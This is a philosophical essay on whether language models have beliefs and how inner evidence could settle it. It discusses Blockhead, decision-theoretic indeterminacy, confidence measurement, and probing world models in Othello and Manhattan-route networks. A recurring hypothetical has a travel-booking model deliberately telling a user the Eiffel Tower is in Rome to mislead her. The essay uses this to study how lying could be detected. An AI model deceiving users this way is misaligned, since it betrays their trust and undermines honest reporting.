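Shevlin is drawn to minimal agents because he thinks belief is a "shallow" concept, meaning that whether something has beliefs depends little on its mechanism. Mental imagery is "deep" by comparison. People who report having no mental images can still do well on tasks that most others solve by picturing a rotated object, and we say that they do it without imagery, not that they have another kind of imagery. An internal realist will object that this assumes what is in dispute, because she thinks belief is deep too. Shevlin acknowledges that realists such as Fodor hold this view, and replies that the answer may depend on what one is trying to explain. Vertebrate and insect eyes, for example, detect light with different kinds of cell. A biologist who studies vertebrate vision will treat the vertebrate kind as essential, while one who studies vision in all animals will look for what the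 kinds share. Similarly, researchers could look for a kind of state common to human beliefs and whatever leads us to attribute beliefs to models. Shevlin admits that they might not find one, but they would have to examine the systems' internal workings to know.

The four positions differ on what evidence from inside a model can show. For Chalmers, only behavior determines whether a system has a quasi-belief, so inner evidence cannot show that it lacks one, though such evidence may help predict behavior that nobody has yet observed. Inner evidence does bear directly on generalized attitudes. For a fictionalist, inner evidence is irrelevant to what is true in the game, but finding states that work as intentions do could undermine the reason for calling this a game. Cappelen and Dever doubt that research on a model's internals can reveal its mental states. But a skeptic could defeat their argument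 by identifying a feature that minds require and showing that language models lack it, and inner evidence might help show this. Someone who accepts mindshaping has the least need to look inside, but might do so to learn how far a correction reached, for example whether training a model to say that the tower is in Paris also changed the state that guides its bookings.

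## Whether systems that behave alike can differ in what they believe

Suppose two travel-booking models would give the same answers and make the same bookings whatever anyone typed. An interpretationist who goes by behavior alone has to say that they have the same beliefs. An internal realist can say that one believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the other believes nothing. The philosopher Ned Block defends this possibility in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by describing a machine, now known as Blockhead, that converses sensibly without thinking.

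### How Blockhead works

Block argues for psychologism, the doctrine that whether behavior is intelligent depends on "the character of the internal information processing that produces it". On this view, two systems could be alike in everything they do, are disposed or able to do, and would have done given different inputs, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process information differently. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being clever. The doctrine bears on belief because something without thoughts presumably has no beliefs.

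He argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The usual objections to behaviorism don't refute this view. A paralyzed person still has the capacity, and so does someone who plays dumb. People can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

Blockhead is supposed to behave like a person without sharing that person's beliefs. Its programmers start with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour, of which there are finitely many. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they answer as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

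When a user types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. When the user types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way for the hour. If the user asks where the Eiffel Tower is, the machine answers "Paris" because the stored string does. If she later says it is in Rome, the machine corrects her because the programmers anticipated that mistake.

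Block extends the idea to a robot. If its eyes deliver pictures made of a fixed number of black and white dots, it can receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, and programmers could in principle store a response to each. He concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

### How large the table would be

Consider inputs of 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Any token can occupy any of the 100 places, so the number of possible inputs is

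50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store one reply, the table would fill 10³⁹⁰ universes. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each place, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ inputs, more than the number of atoms. Block estimates that an hour's conversation of 100 sentences would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

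A language model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters stores everything it has learned in those numbers. Even if each number could hold a complete reply, the model would have a stored reply for only one input in 10⁴⁵⁸. Because it can respond to any of them, it cannot be a full lookup table and must process many different inputs in the same way.

The calculation doesn't rule out that a model memorizes common passages, and "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is common enough to be one of them. The model could also rely on many narrow rules, as some trained networks do. A rule that produces "Paris" whenever three particular tokens appear in three particular positions takes up very little space, but it covers 50,000⁹⁷, or about 10⁴⁵⁶, inputs.

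Block suggests a similar hybrid, which combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. It might be enough to match ordinary people, who get bored and misread sentences. But it would make mistakes on questions that its tricks did not cover, so it would not behave exactly like a system that understood them. Researchers can look for such mistakes in a language model, and an interpretationist can take them into account as she does with ELIZA, so only the full table is a problem for her in principle.

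### Explaining the machine away

The easiest reply is that Blockhead could never exist. Block answers that he needs only a logically possible machine, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good answer to an interpretationist who offers her biconditional as an account of belief, since that account must hold for imaginary systems as well as real ones. It has little force against Cappelen and Dever, who treat behavior only as evidence, because if Blockhead cannot exist, nobody needs to rule it out when judging a good conversationalist.

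Dennett suggested building the physical limit into the definition of intelligence, so that an intelligent system must produce sensible responses without an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that this concedes psychologism, because it sets a condition on internal processing. The condition is also hard to state, since some version of Blockhead may meet it on a short enough test if a system only has to postpone the explosion, and people may not meet it if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether.

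Without a condition like this, an interpretationist cannot dismiss Blockhead the way she dismisses ELIZA, by pointing to a simpler account of the mechanism. Anyone could predict Blockhead's next reply by assuming that it believes the tower is in Paris, but searching its table for the reply would be impossible.

She could instead say that the intelligence belongs to whoever compiled the table. Block agrees that if the machine makes a clever pun, the credit goes to the programmer who thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant until people learn his method. On this reply, the best explanation of Blockhead's answers attributes beliefs to the programmers but not to the machine.

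But then what the machine believes depends on its history as well as its behavior. Block also imagines the same table arising by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to credit, and he thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent. The reply is also of limited use for language models, because although people wrote the training text, nobody wrote most of a model's answers in advance.

Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), denies that Block's lookup-table machine behaves as an intelligent speaker would. He argues that its linguistic behavior, not its inner processing, makes it unintelligent, so the example supports a version of behaviorism. Block answers two possible objections about what the table leaves out. A table from last year contains no opinions about this week's news, but Block replies that someone stranded on an island for 25 years can be intelligent without knowing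 the news. The table also runs out after an hour, but he replies that programmers could make it longer, and that no human could keep talking for 500 years.

Ben-Yami's claim is plausible for any machine of this kind that people might build, since someone would soon make a remark that its builders had not foreseen. It is harder to defend for Block's imaginary machine. Block lets the programmers use a psychological theory to work out exactly what Aunt Bertha would say, so any fault in the machine's replies would also be a fault in hers.

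### Letting the interpreter look inside

An interpretationist can also accept that Blockhead has no beliefs and let the interpreter use facts about its inner workings to conclude this. Lewis's interpreter already knows every physical fact about the system. Byrne allows that if some inner facts rule out belief, an interpretationist can tell the interpreter about them. Interpretationism and psychologism could then both be true.

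However, knowing about the table is not enough for an interpreter to deny that Blockhead has beliefs. Lewis's principles require beliefs that fit the subject's evidence and make sense of its actions, and Blockhead arguably meets both requirements. It says that the tower is in Paris, changes its answers when the user gives it new information, and makes bookings accordingly. The interpreter would need a further principle that working from a table counts against having beliefs. She would also need a reason to accept that principle, and the obvious one is the internal realist's view that beliefs are inner states that cause what we do.

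Davidson also looked beyond behavior, but to a system's connections with the world. Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, illustrates the argument with Robo-John, who responds to everything exactly as John does but came together by chance in a sandstorm. When Robo-John says "Plato was wise", he does not refer to Plato, because he has no suitable causal connection to Plato. Davidson concludes that something without such connections has no concepts and cannot think. The argument would exclude a lookup table that arose by accident, but it would equally exclude a perfect copy of a human brain that arose the same way, so it does not explain why producing responses by lookup would rule out thought.

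Kuczynski also rejects Davidson's conclusion. A brain in a vat might be unable to think about Socrates, but it could still dream and do mathematics. He seems right that missing connections could deprive a system of some thoughts but not all.

### A body run from Mars

Byrne describes a 1983 example from Christopher Peacocke in which a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer stores what a typical human would do given each possible combination of history and present stimulation, so the body behaves just as a person would. Peacocke says that the body has no propositional attitudes and is "just a Martian marionette".

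The computer works much as Blockhead does, but Peacocke puts it in a different place from the body whose behavior we see, so we can ask whose beliefs the behavior expresses. Suppose a customer thinks she is chatting with a travel-booking model, but an employee is secretly typing the replies. The replies express real beliefs, but they are the employee's. Blockhead shows at most that sensible behavior can occur without thought, whereas Peacocke's arrangement shows that an interpreter can attribute real thought to the wrong thing. The customer could not discover her mistake from the transcript alone. An interpreter therefore needs some facts about what produces the behavior, even if she thinks the kind of processing never matters.

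Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable. He argues that the distance and the Martians are misleading details, and that our opinion should stay the same if someone shrank the computer and put it in the body's skull. That seems right. A language model usually runs in a data center far from the user's laptop, and that distance is no reason to deny that it has beliefs. Once the computer is in the skull, the only reason left to deny that the body has beliefs is Block's, that the computer works from a table.

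### Whether internal wiring matters

Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* (2026, forthcoming in *Synthese*) that Blockhead does have beliefs. In his version, a computer takes over from a person's brain and runs a workbook with an enormous number of spreadsheets. Each row lists a possible state of the senses, the signal to send to the muscles and the sheet to open next. The body behaves exactly as before.

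Most functionalists would say that this system has no mind, because its internal wiring is wrong. Pelczar calls their view mainstream functionalism and defends input-output functionalism instead. On his view, what someone believes depends on the signals entering and leaving the brain, or whatever takes its place, and on how later signals depend on earlier ones. This is not quite behaviorism, because a paralyzed person's brain keeps these properties even if her body can do nothing. It still implies that two systems with the same input-output properties have the same beliefs, however differently they work inside.

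He has two main arguments. The first is that beliefs are whatever is primarily responsible for the behavior we take as evidence of belief, and the brain's input-output properties are primarily responsible for that behavior. The second is that brains evolved to think, and natural selection favored some kinds of wiring over others mainly because of the input-output properties they supported. He infers that thinking consists in having such properties.

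Neither argument should persuade an internal realist. The signals that leave the brain are the most immediate causes of movement, but a belief usually causes movement through other states, such as an intention. And even if evolution selected something for its effect, other things with the same effect may not be doing the same thing. Guts evolved because they supply the body with nutrients, but a drip that supplies nutrients does not digest. Pelczar accepts that both arguments are compatible with the view that wiring matters, and he relies on showing that nobody has given a good reason to think it does.

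Pelczar makes a strong case against some of the proposed reasons. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that Blockhead's responses are almost all written down in advance, so its earlier states do not shape its later ones in the right way. Pelczar replies that the sheet now open depends on which sheets were open before and on what the senses have reported since. He adds that he would still have a mind if a demon had written down all his possible responses before he was born. He also denies that efficiency matters, since warm-blooded animals still regulate their temperature even though they spend more energy on it than cold-blooded ones do.

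Pelczar's reply about reasoning is less convincing. For a person to infer from the rooster's crowing that the sun is about to rise, her belief about the sun must depend on her belief about the rooster. Pelczar says that Blockhead's input-output states depend on one another in the same way. That is true as long as nobody alters the workbook. But if someone changed "Paris" to "Rome" in one row, Blockhead would give one wrong answer in one conversation, and every other answer and booking would stay the same, because no single state underlies them all. An internal realist can say that Blockhead lacks the common state that belief requires, but that requirement comes from her own account of belief, not from anything Block has proved.

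Pelczar also describes an operation on a person's brain. Suppose one part of her brain is in one state whenever she believes that *p* and in another whenever she believes that not-*p*. Surgeons switch the state and, at the same moment, rewire that part so that the switch affects nothing else. He argues that her belief has not changed, because the state was correlated with the belief only while the normal connections were in place. A functionalist can agree, since the state no longer plays its old role. The example does show how a probe could give the wrong result, since one trained on that part of the brain before the operation would now indicate a change of belief.

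Pelczar thinks nobody can judge yet whether today's language models have beliefs, but that his arguments make the possibility worth considering. His theory does not specify which systems have beliefs. People have to start from their own case and look for systems whose input-output properties are similar enough to their own, and he does not say how similar they must be.

### What Blockhead's failing would be

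Anyone who agrees that Blockhead has no beliefs has to accept that some inner facts matter to belief. The argument won't persuade someone who, like Pelczar, doesn't share that intuition. Block also considers what he would say if human brains turned out to work like his machine. He isn't sure, but he allows that the word "intelligence" may refer to whatever kind of processing humans have, in which case he would have to call the machine intelligent. This is consistent with his denying that the machine is intelligent, since he has good evidence that brains don't work that way. But this concession suggests that our confidence about Blockhead depends partly on our confidence that our own brains work differently.

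The argument also does not identify which inner facts matter. Block says that the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps related to general principles of learning and problem solving, and wishes he could say more. The table might be disqualified because it has no state that its many answers share, because it cannot learn, or because it has no method for handling remarks its programmers did not foresee. Psychologism rules out only certain ways of producing behavior, so it allows for aliens who think by very different means from ours.

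Block doubts that unintelligent machines like Blockhead share an interesting kind of processing. A computer that calculated the path of every particle in someone's body could also behave just as that person would. He thinks it would arguably not be intelligent either, although it would not use a table of replies. An internal realist therefore cannot use Blockhead to show that beliefs must be sentence-like states, or even that they must have particular causal roles. A language model is far too small to be a complete lookup table, but it could still lack whatever Blockhead lacks.

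## Whether inner facts decide between interpretations that fit behavior equally well

Blockhead raises doubts about whether a system has any beliefs. Even when a system clearly has some, its behavior can leave open which ones. Suppose the travel-booking model tells a user that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. We would expect this answer if the model believes it and is answering honestly, but also if the model believes the tower is in Paris and wants to mislead her.

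More behavior often helps. If the model then books her a trip to Paris, it was probably not mistaken about the tower. If it books Rome, a mistake looks more likely, but a model that wanted her to miss the tower would book Rome too. She could show it a photograph of the tower beside the Seine. A mistaken model should change its answer, but so might a liar who saw that the lie had failed. A better test would reward the model for a true answer. Even then, an interpreter can still say the model is lying by adding a desire, for example that it wants to seem mistaken more than it wants the reward. The principle of charity counts against such additions, but it is a rule for choosing an interpretation, and one can still ask what, if anything, makes the choice correct.

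### Two agents who make the same bets

In decision theory, two rival accounts can match exactly without either being far-fetched. Suppose a bet pays *a* dollars if it rains tomorrow and *b* dollars if it stays dry. Ann thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, and a prize of *x* dollars is worth *x* to her in either case. Ben thinks the probability of rain is only 0.25. But he sells ice cream and earns little when it rains, so *x* dollars are worth 2*x* to him in the rain and two thirds of *x* in dry weather. They value the bet as follows:

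Ann: 0.5 × *a* + 0.5 × *b* = 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*

Ben: 0.25 × 2*a* + 0.75 × (2/3)*b* = 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*

Ann and Ben give every possible bet the same value, so they will always choose alike. More bets can't distinguish them, because a bet reveals only the product of how likely someone thinks an outcome is and how much the prize would then be worth to her. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives a general method for constructing such cases. If we replace each probability *p* with any other probability *q* above zero and multiply the worth of the prize by *p*/*q*, the products stay the same. A third agent could be 99 percent sure of rain and still bet like Ann, if *x* dollars were worth about half of *x* to him in the rain and 50*x* in dry weather.

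New evidence doesn't make their choices differ either. Suppose both hear a forecast that is three times as likely to be issued before rain as before dry weather. Ann's probability of rain rises to 0.75 and Ben's to 0.5. Ann now values the bet at 0.75*a* + 0.25*b*, and Ben values it at *a* + *b*/3. His figure is always four thirds of hers, so they still rank all bets in the same order.

Decision theorists usually get a single answer by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever happens, which they call state-independent utility. Ann's probabilities are then the only ones that fit. But Ben's bets also fit this assumption, even though it is false of him, so bets cannot be evidence for it. Baccelli concludes that the assumption is not about behavior.

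Choosing the wrong interpretation can matter. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a surgeon, Mr. Smith, whose wife is considering an operation that will either cure or kill her and wants his expert opinion. He thinks success and failure equally likely, but if she died he would enjoy money only half as much. He therefore values a bet that pays *a* on success and *b* on failure at 0.5*a* + 0.25*b*, and he bets like someone who thinks success twice as likely as failure. If his wife judged his opinion by his bets, she would be too optimistic.

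The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory derives beliefs from choices, proposed including the operation's outcome in the description of each prize, as in "$50 and the operation has failed." Baccelli objects that Mr. Smith would then have to rank impossible options, such as one that pays "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails.

### What would tell Ann and Ben apart

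Suppose someone promises Ann and Ben $10 each whatever the weather, and gives them a machine that makes rain slightly more likely. Ann has no reason to use it. Ben does, because the $10 would be worth 20 to him in the rain and about 6.7 in dry weather. If using the machine raises his probability of rain from 0.25 to 0.35, the expected worth of the $10 to him rises from 10 to about 11.3.

An agent's influence over events can therefore reveal beliefs that its bets alone do not. Baccelli proved in 2019 that this influence can identify an agent's beliefs completely, but only on further assumptions, including that the worth of a prize in a given state doesn't also depend on which bet the agent took. On the same assumptions, an observer can sometimes recover the beliefs of agents who have no influence over events but don't maximize expected utility, such as those who judge each bet by the most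 pessimistic of several probabilities.

Mr. Smith cannot influence the operation, and he maximizes expected utility. For someone like him, Karni and Schmeidler devised a method that uses preferences no choice could express. He compares lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". The chance of each outcome is stated, so his own opinion of the chances plays no part. His answers show what money is worth to him if the operation succeeds and if it fails, and dividing this out of his bets leaves his beliefs. He has to say what he prefers because nobody can offer him a choice between his wife's certain survival and her certain death. Baccelli argues that any complete solution for an agent without influence must similarly go beyond choices.

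It is easy to get evidence beyond a language model's choices, because the model will answer almost any question about its preferences. But if Ben were a language model and said "25 percent", his answer would settle what he believes only if he were being honest, and the false answer about Rome put honesty in doubt.

### Measuring a language model's confidence

Researchers often estimate how confident a language model is by asking it to state its confidence, by asking the same question many times and counting how often an answer recurs, or by reading off the probabilities that the network gives to tokens such as "Yes" and "No". Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that even if models have credences, these methods may not track them.

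The token probabilities alone allow several answers. Suppose someone asks the model whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and it divides the probability of its next token like this:

| Next token | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "Sure" and other ways of agreeing | 0.10 |
| "No" and other ways of disagreeing | 0.10 |
| "Probably" | 0.20 |
| Anything else | 0.10 |

If the credence is the probability of "Yes", it is 0.50, but that ignores "sure", which means the same here. Adding all the ways of agreeing gives 0.60, but some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the credences for and against would not add up to 1. Dividing the probability of agreement by the total probability of agreement and disagreement gives 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86. This leaves out "probably", which also expresses an opinion about the tower, and Keeling and Street see no obvious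 way to combine the probability of the word "probably" with the degree of confidence it expresses. Rewording the question as "Is it true that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris?" can also change the figures, and asking the same model for a percentage might produce an answer of 95.

Counting repeated answers brings in the user's settings. A network gives each token a score *x*ₖ and converts the scores into probabilities:

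*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ/*T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, which the user can set. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.8 and "Rome" with probability 0.2, or odds of 4 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, and it answers "Paris" 94 percent of the time. At a temperature of 2 the odds are 2 to 1, and it answers "Paris" 67 percent of the time. The weights are the same at every temperature, so if they determine the model's credence, at most one of these frequencies can match it.

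As a remedy, Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from all the tokens instead of only the most likely ones. They still find no account of why the frequencies should match the model's credences. There is also a reason to expect a mismatch. A person who was 80 percent sure that the tower is in Paris, and who wanted to be right, would say "Paris" every time instead of saying "Rome" one time in five.

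A model's stated confidence is a better measure of its credence than Keeling and Street suggest. They object that the model picks its answer partly at random, so any one report could have been different. But people's reports vary too, and researchers can collect many reports from a model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, such reports tracked the credences inferred from the models' decisions fairly well. Keeling and Street argue from how the methods work and don't measure how much the results differ in practice. Even so, a number inferred from a model's decisions is its credence only if the researchers are right about what the model values, as Ben's bets show.

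How much these measurement problems matter depends on what a credence is. Keeling and Street say it is a mental state that helps cause behavior, and they argue that most scientists who attribute credences to models mean the same. On that view, every method could give the same figure and still be wrong. An interpretationist holds that a model's credence is the figure assigned by the best account of all its behavior. If the methods give different figures, she treats those results as more behavior to account for, and if no figure fits, she concludes that the model has no precise credence.

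A state inside a model can be open to more than one interpretation, just as an answer can, so looking inside doesn't automatically settle which interpretation is correct. Keeling and Street point out that a probe that detected desires could still tell true statements from false ones if the model's desires were stronger for true statements.

### Believing, accepting and believing in fragments

Someone who believes that only thirty guests will come to her party may order food for forty because running out would be embarrassing. She treats the larger number as good enough to act on without believing it, an attitude the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede ask how anyone would show that a language model believes things rather than merely accepting them. Acceptance could guide what the model writes,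 cover many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could largely meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for belief.

Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by varying the evidence and the stakes separately. Belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance also varies with what is at stake. For example, a user might tell the travel-booking model that she thinks a museum opens at ten. The researchers could then make the consequences of arriving at the wrong time much worse for her, without giving the model new evidence, and see whether it still treats ten o'clock as settled.

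Stakes also change what a believer should do, so this test needs care. Suppose the model is 90 percent sure of the opening time and checking takes 1 unit of effort. If a mistake would mean a loss of 5 units, the expected loss from not checking is 0.5, so checking isn't worth it. If a mistake would mean a loss of 100, the expected loss is 10, so the model should check even though its belief hasn't changed. The researchers therefore need to see whether the model's estimate of the opening time changes with the stakes, not just whether it checks.

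Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to draw this distinction, and they conclude that researchers have to observe behavior across many contexts. This is a good objection to relying on a probe trained once on a list of true and false statements, but a weaker one to inner evidence in general, since researchers could record the same internal state while varying the stakes.

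They raise a similar problem about fragmented belief, an idea they take from the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo. On this view, what someone believes may vary with context. A man may dial his mother's number without hesitation yet be unable to write it down. If a model says that the tower is in Rome but books a trip to Paris, it may be lying, or it may have the right information available for booking but not for answering questions. A lying model should be able to answer "Paris" as soon as the truth serves its purposes, whereas one with fragmented beliefs would go on answering "Rome" even when that kept it from getting something it wanted.

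### Whether anything is left to decide

Three imaginary machines take bets on the weather and do nothing else. The first stores Ann's two probabilities and what money is worth to her, and multiplies them for each bet. The second does the same with Ben's numbers. The third stores only the two products, 0.5 and 0.5. All three accept and refuse the same bets.

One can say that there is no fact about which probabilities any of them assigns. W. V. Quine reached a similar conclusion about language, arguing that different translations of a speaker's words can fit everything the speaker is disposed to do, and that since nothing else could determine what the words mean, no fact makes one translation right. Byrne notes that Davidson and Dennett both accept a version of this thesis, on which it is at least sometimes indeterminate what someone believes. An interpreter still may not credit someone with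 a belief and deny it to a physically identical person in identical surroundings. She has to say of both that it is indeterminate whether they have it.

One objection to indeterminacy is that a witness who said something false either lied or made a mistake, whether or not anyone can find out which. A defender of indeterminacy can agree about every witness we are likely to meet. A lying witness differs from a mistaken one in many things she would say or do, for example to an accomplice, and the best interpretation takes these into account. The defender says there is nothing to find out only where no such difference exists. If two accounts fit the behavior equally well, we cannot tell from behavior which is true. To conclude that neither is true, we must also assume that nothing besides behavior could make one true, and that assumption needs an argument. Byrne traces Quine's confidence on this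 point to verificationism, which few philosophers now accept. It is roughly the view that a claim has no meaning beyond what would count as evidence for it.

An internal realist says that the first machine gives rain a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.25, because those are the numbers they use. She would decide in the same way whether the false answer about the tower was a lie. If a state that stands for the tower's being in Paris is active in the model, and another process turns it into the answer "Rome" to mislead the user, the model lied. But internal realism does not guarantee an answer. The third machine has no separate states for probability and worth, so she has to agree with Quine about that machine.

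The second machine also causes her some trouble, because it multiplies 0.25 by 2, and the result would be the same if 2 were the probability and 0.25 the worth. A probability can't be 2, but if the designers rescaled the numbers, the multiplication wouldn't show which was which. Her best reply is to look at what changes each number. The number that changes when a forecast arrives represents how likely rain is, and the number that changes when Ben gives up selling ice cream represents what money is worth in the rain. If neither number ever changed, she would have little reason to call either of them a belief. The same reply works against Keeling and Street's worry about probes, since a state that follows the evidence whatever the model's goals are behaves like a belief rather than a desire.

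A middle position is that inner facts decide between interpretations only if they change what we should expect in situations nobody has tested. On this view, the stored numbers matter because we can use them to predict what would happen if someone connected the machines to the device that makes rain likelier. With a guaranteed $10, the second machine would switch the device on, and the first would have no reason to. If the inner difference could never affect what the machines did, then it would not matter to what they believe.

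It is hard to say which situations count. If they include engineers changing a stored number, almost any inner difference will alter some prediction, and the position becomes hard to distinguish from internal realism. The best answer is to count only situations that a system could meet in use, including new tools, new information and further training, and to treat engineers' changes as a way to forecast what it would do in those situations. This gives interpretationists good reason to look inside the system. A developer who had only seen the second machine place bets would want to know about its stored numbers before giving it any control over the weather. An internal realist will object that this reverses the explanation, because the machine would switch the device on as a result of the probabilities and values it already had. The objection is hard to answer when the machine does store them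 separately, but researchers would have to find out whether a language model does so.

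## World models: evidence from board games, street routes and orbits

Language models learn from text about almost everything, which makes it hard to check what they store. Researchers have therefore trained similar networks on one small subject, such as a board game, so that they know all the facts and can compare them with the network's activations. They want to know whether the network has a world model, an inner representation of the situation behind its training data. If it does, that representation is a good candidate for a set of beliefs.

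### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. Someone who hears only a list of moves must track many color changes to know which moves are legal.

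In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on such lists, with each game given as a string of square names, to predict the next square. The data did not include the board, the rules or the fact that C4 is next to B4. One version learned from tournament games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17 percent for the tournament version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

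Going by this behavior, one could say the network believes there is a white disc on E6 whenever it predicts the moves that such a disc would allow. But it might have memorized games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. It still predicted an illegal move only 0.02 percent of the time on games outside its training data. This result rules out a lookup table of whole games, but the network could still have relied on shallow statistics about which moves tend to follow which.

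To find out, they trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. Linear probes, which can only detect a direction in the activations, were wrong more than 20 percent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of processing were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time, against about 25 percent on an untrained network. The comparison with an untrained network matters because a flexible probe might compute the board by itself from traces of the moves.

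They then adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite color, and compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. These predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the same board. The method worked even on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. No game contains those boards, so the network can't have memorized the right moves for them.

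In one example, the network restored the disc's original color in the next layer, and the researchers' change lasted only when they repeated it in later layers. One would expect this if the state depends on the moves played so far, much as a belief depends on evidence. The internal tests supported the attribution because they showed that the network had a state that tracked the board and used that state to predict moves.

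### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated, nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler, linear form. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify discs as "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) or "yours". These probes were right up to 99.6 percent of the time, while linear probes for black and white never did better than 75 percent.

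The players alternate, so a black disc that is "mine" at one move is "yours" at the next. If the network stores "mine", the same direction stands for black on odd turns and for white on even ones, and no linear probe for black can succeed on both. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc just by adding a vector to the activations at each layer. Flipping left 0.10 errors per case, and erasing a disc in the same way left 0.02.

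An interpreter who said the network believes E6 is white would have been slightly wrong about the content of the belief. She could not have discovered this from the network's moves, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions. As with Ann and Ben's bets, two interpretations fit the behavior equally well, and here evidence from inside the network favors one of them.

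The more flexible probes also recovered black and white, so the network contained that information too, and the matter isn't completely settled. The case for "mine" and "yours" is that they are easier to read and change, and that some parts of the network attend only to one player's moves. Nanda and colleagues admit that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. For example, if a network that calculates gravity stored the square of a distance, one could call that a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square.

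### Many narrow rules

A person would work out the board by replaying the game move by move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this design would need one layer per move to do that, or up to 60 layers, and this one has eight.

Researchers who traced the network's computation in 2024 concluded that it combines many narrow rules instead. One rule is that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the discs on B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. Other units respond to the number of moves played, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game. Hundreds of units each respond to disc arrangements that make one particular square legal. The researchers could not rule out that the network also uses a single concise method, but they thought a collection of separate rules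 was more likely.

The network can also predict some legal moves without using the stored board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. By then most of the remaining empty squares may be legal, so a simpler clue could be enough. But changing the stored board in the second half of the game did change the predictions, with 0.112 errors per case against 1.988 without the change. The stored board seems to be one of several influences on the predictions, and its share shrinks as the game goes on.

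### Seven more models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, some with about 7 billion parameters. After training on enough random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between about 3 and 6 percent.

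Yuan and Søgaard also searched for a simple transformation that would turn one model's activations into another's, without using information about which activations belonged to the same position. After the transformation, the similarity between pairs of models trained on random games ranged from 73 to 97 percent. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

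It looks weaker to me than the earlier interventions.

 

The comparison used versions trained on only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, BART and Mistral, the most similar pair, still predicted illegal moves about a third of the time, so their similarity can't show that either represents the board accurately. The result does suggest that different designs learn something in common from the same moves. To show that the larger models use a stored board, someone would have to flip its discs as Li and colleagues did.

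### Driving through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each route listed the starting point, the destination and every turn. One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, and one from random walks through the streets. The shortest-route network found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97 percent of the time, so a passenger might well say that it knew the streets.

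Vafa and colleagues explain why consistently making legal moves is weak evidence that a program represents the board. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions without storing anything about the board.

They therefore used harder tests, almost all of them behavioral. One checked whether the network allowed the same continuations for two rides that had reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the random-walk network scored 0.50 and the shortest-route network 0.10. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, which had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct routes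 at the network's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors could not explain the network's map.

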